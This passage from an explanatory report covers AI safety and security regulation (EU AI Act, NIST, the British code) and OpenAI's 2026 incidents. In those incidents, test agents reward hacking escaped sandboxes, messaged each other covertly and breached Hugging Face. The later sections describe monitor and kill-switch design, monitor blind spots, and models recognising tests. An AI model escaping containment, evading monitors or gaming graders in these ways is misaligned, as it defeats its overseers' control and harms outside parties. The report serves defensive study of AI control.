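Khlaaf's template has no field for the degree of control, although this part of the standard seems better suited to learned components than the matrix is. Nobody can analyse a network's weights the way engineers analyse code, so an autonomous network that could kill people would probably count as high-risk by default. When the possible harm is catastrophic, an independent safeguard that can stop the network in time would not reduce the analysis required. The standard drops code analysis only if a person or another system has to complete each command and redundant, independent safeguards cover every identified hazard. AcqNotes'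 *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for people who buy military equipment, says the standard requires an assessment of hazards from AI, but that wording does not appear in the scope of the 2012 edition.

Dobbe would rely less on probabilities. He recommends that engineers identify states the system must never enter and then set constraints to prevent them. The lane-change rule is one such constraint, since an engineer can enforce it without knowing how often cars cut in front of vans.

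### Outside the declared domain

An ODD protects people only if something keeps the system inside it. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot struck a lorry crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. According to Dobbe, US investigators found that the car could not recognise the crossing lorry, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that went against Tesla's written guidance. Dobbe concludes that the maker should either enable the system to detect predictable dangers like this one or restrict it to situations where its errors can't create a hazard.

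Attackers make the problem worse because they look for inputs outside the ODD. The Department of Defense's definitions are little help, since a "mishap" in its standard means *unintentional* harm. Khlaaf covers attackers by including threats among the hazards and treating the vector as an attack surface. This reminds assessors to consider attacks, but it doesn't stop attackers from using inputs outside the ODD. A car can at least measure rain and check a map for the type of road, but a language model receives only text, and a user can falsely describe almost any request as work on a web shop.

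Suppose that a filter tries to block requests outside the ODD. Let u be the share of requests that fall outside it, q the share of those that the filter misses, and h₁ and h₂ the chances that a request causes harm inside and outside the ODD. The overall chance of harm per request is

R = (1 − u)·h₁ + u·q·h₂

With invented values of u = 1%, q = 10%, h₁ = 1 in 100,000 and h₂ = 5%, R is about 6 in 100,000. A hazard analysis limited to the intended use would miss more than four fifths of that, because it comes from outside the ODD. If attackers learn to get past the filter nine times out of ten, R rises to about 46 in 100,000, even if they send no more requests than before.

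In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend treating learned components as untrusted and checking them with separate "guards" while the system runs. They also discuss dividing the operating conditions into smaller sets, called micro-ODDs. Where possible, a guard should be conventional software that engineers fully understand, but it often needs AI of its own to interpret images or language, and an attacker may be able to fool that too. Adaptive attacks got past most of the twelve language-model defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested.

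Dobbe and Raji advise expecting models to fail and examining whether the fail-safes work. At the web shop, the most dependable fail-safe would be a limit on what the assistant can do. If it can suggest code but has no password for the customer database and can't publish changes to the website, a successful attack on the assistant doesn't immediately expose anyone's data. The attacker still has to get malicious code past a programmer's review and the shop's security tests.

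## European and American rules on safety, security and development practice

Khlaaf's procedure helps only if a company chooses to use it. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require some of the same work for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that helps a bank decide whom to lend to. American agencies have so far relied on voluntary guidance.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

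Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lives. The provider is usually the company that develops and sells the system. The European Commission's online edition of the text, *Article 15*, adds a short summary that isn't legally binding.

Paragraph 4 covers accidents. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system itself or its environment. Providers may use redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs shape its later inputs, the kind of feedback loop that Sculley and colleagues warned about.

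Attacks come under paragraph 5. The system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five things. For a bank's lending model, they might look like this:

- data poisoning: a data supplier's employee adds false repayment records to the training data;
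- model poisoning: the bank builds on a ready-made network in which someone has hidden a backdoor;
- adversarial examples, or model evasion: an applicant fills in a form so that the model scores it too highly;
- confidentiality attacks: an outsider reconstructs customers' records from the model's answers;
- model flaws: these are not attacks at all, and the term could cover almost any weakness in the model.

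The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits some of these attackers poorly. The applicant is authorised to submit a form, and a bank employee who tampers with the data is hardly a third party. Siva Kumar and colleagues had already observed in 2019 that many attacks on models don't break any access rule. The article explicitly lists evasion, so lawmakers probably meant to include the applicant, but a provider could dispute this.

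The work required by Articles 9 and 10 produces much of the evidence that a provider needs. Under Article 9, the provider manages risk throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and test the system before release against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. Under Article 10, the training and test data have to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the provider has to consider where the data came from. Recording who supplied each item would help with both Article 10 and Article 15, because a false repayment record, for example, is a data error under the first and may be an attack under the second.

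A high-risk system therefore needs evidence on both accidents and attacks before it goes on sale, but the Act doesn't require one analysis to cover both. Two teams could prepare the evidence separately and combine it only in the final file. Both might then miss that a fail-safe added for robustness, such as refusing every loan when a data feed fails, gives an attacker an easy way to stop all lending.

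### Later dates and an unfinished standard

Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the lending model, originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, entered into force six days before that deadline. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems embedded in products have until 2 August 2028. ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’* had reported these dates when negotiators reached the deal. Cars and aircraft have their own sector rules, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to the stop-sign detector, but the EU has to take the article into account when it writes new rules for those sectors.

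The official reason for the delay was that the supporting standards weren't ready. In TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen says that standards and guidelines should be in place before the duties apply, and denies that the Commission is backing down. The lawyer Andres Ojaver gives a similar explanation in Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026) and adds that the Act also has to fit with the EU's data protection and cybersecurity laws. Standards matter because, once the Commission has published a reference to one, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers.

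In May 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC issued prEN 18282, a draft cybersecurity standard for Article 15(5). CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five items from the Act. Separate clauses cover tests for poisoning, evasion and leaks, red-team tests, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. Providers don't need a second risk management system for this work. They add the threats they find to the overall process, much as security managers pass threats to safety managers under BSI's code for connected vehicles.

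The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation". Hendrycks and colleagues criticised this narrow version of the problem in 2021. The Act's wording, which the draft repeats in its scope, covers any input designed to cause a mistake. A loan application with large, carefully chosen changes would fall under the Act but perhaps not under the draft's definition.

The draft devotes little space to software engineering. Ordinary computer security is outside its scope, and its advice to apply good software engineering practice is in an annex of recommended controls. Leaving out ordinary security avoids duplicating other standards, but the glue code around a model could be left out of both the draft and those standards.

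In Germany, comments on the cybersecurity draft closed on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) by DIN, the German standards body. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November as the closing date for comments on the companion standard on risk management, less than 13 months before the first deadline. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that an AI standard could skip the final formal vote if its enquiry, the round of national comments and voting, had a positive result. The committee would then deal with comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the cybersecurity draft takes this route, its narrow definition could be published unchanged even if a reviewer correctly objects to it.

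### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single use to assess, which was also the problem for Khlaaf's method. The Act places separate duties on developers of such models, and stricter ones on those whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers a way to meet the stricter duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these developers to test and secure their models.

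A signatory first writes a framework that describes its processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, interprets these processes as covering five of the Code's ten commitments: identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, applying safety measures, and applying security measures.

The signatory has to consider at least four safety risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. It evaluates the model for each risk and compares the results with criteria it set in advance. If a risk is too high, the signatory can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests or restrict access.

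The signatory states which attackers its security protections must stop. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the protections have to cover the physical infrastructure as well as the model, and prevent theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release throughout the model's life. They also have to address insiders, whereas it is unclear whether Article 15 covers them. The safety measures depend on this protection because a thief can run a stolen model without its filters or monitoring.

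The signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and reports serious incidents. It must report a serious security breach, such as theft of the weights, within five days of learning of it.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* often requires signatories to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk, so they have to keep up as methods improve. But the regulated companies themselves develop most of the state of the art in testing large models. If they all do less, it becomes harder for the Commission to show that any one of them has fallen behind.

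Companies don't have to sign the Code of Practice, and they may show in other ways that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had signed the Code, Meta had refused, and xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Act's duties apply to all six companies. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

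### An AI supplement to ordinary secure development

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a voluntary set of practices for building software with fewer vulnerabilities, similar in purpose to Microsoft's SDL. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends the SSDF to AI. It keeps most of the original tasks and adds recommendations to them.

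| Task | For ordinary software | Added for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | Let only authorised people, tools and services reach the code | Protect weights, training pipelines and reward models (networks that score a model's answers during training); allow only indirect access to weights |
| Model the risks | Use threat modelling or a similar method | Include poisoned training data, stolen weights and misconfigured data pipelines |
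| Let customers check integrity | Provide information that reveals tampering | Supply hashes or signatures for the model, its components and its documentation |

Other tasks are entirely new. Organisations should protect their training data and weights from unauthorised changes, check the integrity of data before using it, and monitor development environments for suspicious activity. These tasks address several of the gaps that Siva Kumar and colleagues found in Microsoft's process in 2020.

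Booth and colleagues acknowledge the problem that prevented requirements from being fully traced in aviation. Developers can track versions of the code that defines a model, but the final weights exist only after training, and it is hard to track everything that went into them. Organisations should therefore apply secure practices as far as they can and document the gaps, which could be very informative for customers.

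Booth and colleagues rate archiving each release as low priority, and they ask organisations only to consider keeping their training data, "if feasible". This advice is too weak for a small model. The delivery company with the poisoned ice reports could restore a clean model only because it had dated copies of its data. Storing the data for a large language model costs far more, which may explain the caution.

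The document covers only cybersecurity and excludes deployment, operation and most of data governance. Booth and colleagues describe it as a starting point that organisations should adapt, not a checklist.

NIST wrote the document under a presidential order that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The guidance was voluntary, so the revocation did not change its legal force. It builds on version 1.1 of the SSDF. NIST released a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025, so the AI additions have to be matched to the new text.

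### Incident handling for training runs

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. That summer, several developers had reported that their models had escaped test environments. The document's title refers to "super intelligence" because, as ExecutiveGov reports, an executive order directs agencies to use that term instead of AI.

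The practices apply NIST's general guidance on incident response, SP 800-61, to model training. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an analysis by lawyers, divides the practices into five phases. To *prepare*, developers limit each agent's access to what its task requires, build ways to stop it, and assume that it will find mistakes in the controls. They start a training run only when senior leaders accept the risk. To *detect* problems, they define what the agent may do, monitor it at several levels, from the model to the network, and keep the monitoring out of the agent's reach.

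Developers *respond* by stopping the agent, pausing similar ones, and preserving the model and its logs as evidence. They *recover* by rebuilding from verified copies and checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. They *report* the incident to the people and organisations affected and, as the law requires, to the authorities, and they share information with the public where appropriate.

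Most of this would be familiar to any incident-response team. But a model in training, unlike an ordinary program, can learn from the response to an incident, so recovery must not reinforce the unwanted behaviour or make it harder to detect. For example, if developers penalise an agent whenever a monitor catches it leaving its test environment, training could favour agents that stay inside, but it could also favour agents that leave without being caught.

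The agencies use the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls. Actions that an attacker caused through a backdoor or an instruction hidden in a web page count as instructed, so they are not control incidents. This definition uses intent to separate accidents from attacks, much as Lin and colleagues do. But in the first hours of an incident, responders may not know whether an agent acted on its own or followed hidden instructions, so they need the same evidence in both cases.

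TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that the NIST practices are mainly for developers. By the author's count, about half of the incidents that developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. He also notes that the recommended monitoring leaves out the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on other systems. The practices do ask developers to notify affected parties and share timelines with them. That helps a victim investigate, but a company that has to wait for a developer's notice will learn of the intrusion late. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the practices do leave this gap in protection for victims.

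NIST plans further guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that an updated SP 800-61 may have one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The plan came out of a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants said that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. They also warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to several connected services.

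### The British code and how the texts compare

The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles range from designing a system for security to disposing safely of old data and models. Under the code, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again, which suits retrained models. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is more specific than Article 15 of the AI Act and covers both developers and operators, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption that a system complies with the Act.

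| Text | Binding force | Audience | Evidence demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical file, test results, and performance levels declared in the instructions |
| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Framework, a report on each model, incident reports |
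| SP 800-218A | Voluntary | Producers and buyers of generative models and systems | No fixed set; may include statements of where data came from |
| October 2026 practices | Voluntary | Organisations that train or test advanced agents | Logs, report after an incident, written decision to restart |
| British code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Developers, operators and others in the supply chain | Documentation and security tests |

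Voluntary texts can gain force in other ways. Booth and colleagues suggest that AI buyers and producers agree on who will carry out each practice and how each party will show that it has done so, and a producer that signs such an agreement is bound by it. The lawyers in National Law Review expect the October practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. They also expect the practices' definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. Congress may also make some reporting compulsory. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

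### Vague duties, missing tests and cost

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding article on general-purpose models. One obvious difficulty is that Article 15 uses "appropriate" six times without defining it. Some vagueness is defensible, because the Act covers systems as different as lending software and lifts, and a single required level of accuracy would be wrong for most of them. Standards are meant to supply the details. But the draft cybersecurity standard lets a provider replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another and justify the choice in its documentation. The provider of a lending model normally assesses its own compliance, so it may be a long time before anyone else examines that justification.

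The texts also set no minimum standard for resistance to attack. Under one paragraph of Article 15, the Commission is to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but that paragraph doesn't mention cybersecurity. The October practices recommend attacking the controls before use, and the Code requires evaluations, but neither sets a maximum success rate for attackers.

A pass mark would be hard to choose. Suppose that a system had to withstand 3,000 attempts at a stated kind of attack without a failure. By the rule of three, a pass would support a success rate of at most one in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the chance that an attacker gets through at least once in N independent attempts is

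1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

With 3,000 attempts, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 95%. A system could therefore pass the test even though an attacker who tried as often as the testers did would probably succeed. With only five attempts, the chance is about 0.5%. A pass mark therefore needs a limit on attempts, and a bank can enforce one on loan applications more easily than a chatbot's owner can on anonymous users.

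A fixed test also shows little about how well a system resists attackers who adapt, and developers can tune a system to pass it. A better rule would require testers to adapt their attacks too, and to state how much time, access and knowledge they had. The clause on attacker knowledge in the draft European standard is a step towards such a rule.

Companies also object to the cost. TRT World cites media reports that large American and European technology firms lobbied the EU to ease its rules. The 2026 changes also extended some exemptions for smaller companies. Mark Weir of the security company Check Point told ITPro that the changes would remove "genuine friction" by reducing overlapping duties. He added that without clear guidance, even well-meaning organisations struggle to turn broad principles into consistent practice, so some of the cost comes from the vagueness of the rules.

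The largest developers already do some of this work. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with practices that leading AI companies had adopted voluntarily. Where the two match, the added work is mostly documentation and reporting. A small provider of high-risk systems may have to start from nothing, and the later deadlines help it most. It would still be unwise to wait for the final standard before recording where training data come from. Those records will be useful under both Article 10 and Article 15 whatever the standard contains, and a provider may be unable to reconstruct them two years after buying the data.

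## OpenAI's security conditions on training in 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was one of the developers whose models had escaped before the October practices appeared. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and by the end of September OpenAI had twice paused training of its most capable models. Research on those models must now meet security conditions before it can go ahead.

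### The July attack

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses on released models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents communicated through unapproved channels, reached the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

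The agents were mostly looking for answers to test tasks, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. Looking for answers this way is a form of reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues classed as an accident in 2016. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the right answer but reasoned that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

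A team at OpenAI noticed an agent's unapproved messages and internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how significant these signs were, so their staff repaired the affected service and the tests resumed. The main intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. One of OpenAI's own alerts led to an investigation on 19 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

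The evidence for the attack is good. Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently, and two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the agents' behaviour in August. Much of what follows, including the costs and the performance of the new safeguards, relies on OpenAI's own account.

### Two pauses and a restart

In a post of 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the attack. Critical is the higher of two thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. Since 2025, the policy has required safeguards while a model with critical capabilities is being developed, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

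On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller ones. Like Microsoft's halt in 2002, the pause gave engineers time for security work that the schedule had not allowed for. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

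OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In its own post, however, it attributed the slowdown to two developments, the Hugging Face incident and Astra. Both statements could be true if Astra alone would have forced the same changes. But right after the attack, before the finding about Astra, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet.

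The second pause followed a smaller breach. On 20 September, a model in training used a network configuration error to contact an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from IT之家, says that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, which matches the 1 October restart date in The Insider's Russian report, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The breach came a month after OpenAI described stronger network isolation, which it was still putting in place. The models resumed training without internet access.

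OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes the resulting system in three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests a model in sandboxes. Employees then use the model for practical work, and finally outsiders get access. A model needs a safety review to move between stages. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, with oversight from a board committee, so it is unclear how often anyone outside the responsible teams has to agree.

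During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. As the model gets more access, OpenAI relies more on alignment, along with controls in the surrounding system. Employees can let a model use the internet and the company's Slack messages and code. Evidence from the research stage is weakest for this kind of access, because a contained model has had little opportunity to misuse it.

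### The model as a possible attacker

Besides protecting the model from outsiders, as in most of the security work described so far, OpenAI's engineers have to protect the training computers and other companies from the model.

The idea had precedents. Google DeepMind's 2025 roadmap had proposed treating a model like an untrustworthy employee. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned that tests before release do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. It compared powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before anyone deploys them. Before July, OpenAI had monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack.

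Under Microsoft's SDL, the central security team carries out its last review before the software ships, which is early enough if harm can begin only after release. A model that can attack from inside the laboratory may do harm months earlier, so OpenAI made security a condition for starting or continuing a training job. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, says in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers must wait "as long as it takes" for their workloads to meet the requirements before they can proceed.

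Like other reward hacking, the attack is hard to classify as a safety or a security problem, because no person intended it. This makes little difference to the engineers who guard a network, because a barrier that stops a human intruder can also stop an agent. It matters more in the choice of other remedies, because a company can train its own model differently but can't change what a human intruder wants.

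Most of OpenAI's conditions come from established software and security engineering.

| Condition | Established practice | What is different when the model may attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer standing privileges | Least privilege: each program gets only the access it needs | The model writes new code as it works, so engineers can't list its needs exactly |
| Isolation | Sandboxes, virtual machines and separate networks, so that one break is not enough | The attacker starts inside and can try again in every run |
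| Staged reviews | Approval before software moves to the next stage | The first approval comes before training continues |
| Stop conditions | Incident response and emergency stops | Agents can act faster than the people who respond |
| Write-once records | Audit trails that nobody can edit | The records include the model's written reasoning |
| Monitoring | Detection of intruders from their activity | Detectors also read signals inside the network |
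| Evidence of alignment | No close equivalent | The developer has to judge what the model tends to do, as well as what it can reach |

### How OpenAI stops a run

OpenAI's monitoring has several levels. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, and other models examine anything suspicious, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

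This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, C the cost of an unnecessary pause and B the cost of letting a breach continue. Pausing is cheaper on average when p·B > (1 − p)·C, which means

p > C/(B + C)

If a breach would do 99 times as much harm as a pause, staff should pause whenever the chance of a real breach is above 1%. Few alerts will seem that unlikely to be real breaches after half an hour of inconclusive investigation, so the rule is sensible as long as false alarms don't wear out the people who respond to them.

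Since November, a central service called Control Room has carried out the stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job gets an identification number. Before a model produces output for a job, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once someone stops the job, Control Room refuses these requests. A refusal may not take effect for up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions. OpenAI put the check in this software because it is more uniform than the code of individual jobs, which researchers constantly change.

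The 35 seconds are a small part of the total delay. If everyone only just meets the targets, more than an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and the stop. In July, one agent gave another a deadline of six minutes. The response to the September breach was faster. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

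If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests. Stopping by default suits a training run much better than it suited the golf cart, because an interrupted run rarely endangers anyone, whereas a cart that stops in a junction is dangerous. An attacker who disabled Control Room could still halt OpenAI's research. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the rest of a research job may keep running after the model stops responding. An agent might therefore leave a harmful program running, and only the sandbox would contain it. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or acted on false alerts.

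OpenAI replayed the July attack and found that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's best-looking monitoring result, but it is close to testing a model on its training data, because OpenAI had studied the same incident to improve the monitors' detection of such behaviour. The September alert is better evidence because the breach was new, although one success doesn't show how many breaches the monitors miss.

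Between 21 July and 11 August, the external evaluators METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in an earlier version of the system. They have not verified OpenAI's fixes, and OpenAI could redact their public summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they estimated only about 75 to 94% of the internal traffic from OpenAI's more capable agents was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI was already expanding the system during their visit.

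### Weaknesses in the permitted connections

After July, OpenAI reduced the number of connections between its training environments and the outside world, keeping some for measurements, logging and authentication. It then had agents based on its strongest models attack these environments. According to OpenAI's post of 23 October, as reported by Business Standard, the agents found weaknesses "in almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access.

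The number of connections matters because an agent needs only one. If there are k connections and each has an exploitable weakness with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is open is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each of ten connections has a 90% chance of a weakness, a way out is practically certain. Even if repairs reduce that chance, q, to 5%, the chance that at least one connection is open is about 40%. Removing connections works better than repairing them, which supports OpenAI's decision to train without live internet access. The finding relies on OpenAI's own account, but the company had little reason to invent something so unflattering.

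Some of the weak services existed for safety and security. Engineers need logs to investigate an attack and authentication to keep intruders out. But each service also runs ordinary code that an agent can attack, like the glue code that surrounds most models. A security team therefore needs to check what each tool it adds to a training environment could let an agent attack.

OpenAI's October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, also lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and communication between supposedly isolated tasks among the red team's findings. The company installed patches, tightened the network restrictions and told the makers of the affected products. It continues to run red-team tests.

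Using the strongest available models as attackers makes the tests realistic, because their abilities are similar to those of the models the sandbox has to contain. But a sandbox that contains this year's models may not contain a more capable successor. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, and a model that might attack the network could also fail to report a weakness it finds. Planting known flaws to check whether the model reports them would reduce this risk, although a capable model might recognise them as planted.

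### Evidence of alignment

OpenAI describes alignment as making systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight. In August, it began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training". Established engineering has no close equivalent, because engineers don't normally ask whether a pump or a web server would try to get round its controls if it had the chance.

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers clean up training tasks so that cheating doesn't earn a high score, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds beyond which training can't continue. The automatic graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training could reward reasoning that looks innocent, and the monitors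 that read this reasoning would become less useful.

The rule of three is too optimistic if the model recognises some of the tests. If it recognises a share r of n clean tests and behaves well in those, only the remaining tests count, and the limit on its rate of misbehaviour p becomes

p ≤ 3/(n·(1 − r))

If the model recognises none of 3,000 clean tests, the limit is one in 1,000, but it rises to one in 100 if the model recognises 90% of them. A developer therefore needs to measure recognition as well as behaviour.

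Even a low rate may also be too high. After the July attack, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses instead of the bare test setup. If the rate fell from one run in ten to one in 1,000 (invented figures), 5,000 runs would still produce about five attempts. The agents in July also shared what they discovered, so one agent's success could help many others.

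OpenAI uses smaller runs to gather the evidence it needs before a large run. But the company says that each new level of capability brings new complexity, and in 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues warned about abilities that appear only as models grow. Small runs can show that the safeguards work and that a training method doesn't encourage cheating, but they are weaker evidence about what a much larger model will do. A developer therefore also needs to pause the large run several times to test the model.

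### Safety cases as an aspiration

OpenAI wants to bring these kinds of evidence together in one document. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, it argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

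Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. They counted training and fine-tuning as development, so their argument covers the period in which the 2026 breaches occurred. It does not require developers to wait for a mature science of AI, and a written argument at least lets reviewers see what the developer has assumed.

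In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan questioned the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. They define a safety case as requiring a *defensible* argument. This is a problem when a company writes and approves its own safety case, because someone has to be in a position to challenge the argument, as in aviation, where a regulator can refuse the certificate.

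Their definition also requires a system and a context, and neither is straightforward during training. The system changes with every update, like aircraft components that keep learning in service, which EASA considers incompatible with current certification. The context is still easier to define than for a released chatbot, because OpenAI controls the computers, the network and the tasks. OpenAI could therefore base the case mainly on containment, arguing that the environment will hold the model whatever the model does.

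Such an argument would still depend on the model's abilities, which training is supposed to increase. It would also have to show that the layers of protection fail separately. Suppose that a model attempts a breakout in one run in 1,000, that the sandbox fails against one attempt in 100, and that the monitors miss one breakout in ten. If these events were independent, an unnoticed breakout would occur once in a million runs. But a model that is skilled enough to leave the sandbox may also be skilled enough to hide from the monitors. If it always hid successfully, the figure would be one in 100,000. (All these numbers are invented, and nobody has published reliable ones.)

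By 9 November, six weeks after it had called safety cases an aspiration, OpenAI required an approved one for every research job with agents. The term probably now covers a shorter and less rigorous document, though OpenAI may instead have made fast progress. The requirement is still a useful control if someone can refuse approval and sometimes does. Outsiders can infer little from the phrase "approved safety case" until OpenAI publishes an example or lets an independent reviewer examine some.

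### Cost, delay and competition

OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference (running a model to produce output) that it monitors. If monitored inference makes up 60% of the computing in a training run, for example, the whole run needs about 12% more. The share varies considerably between kinds of work.

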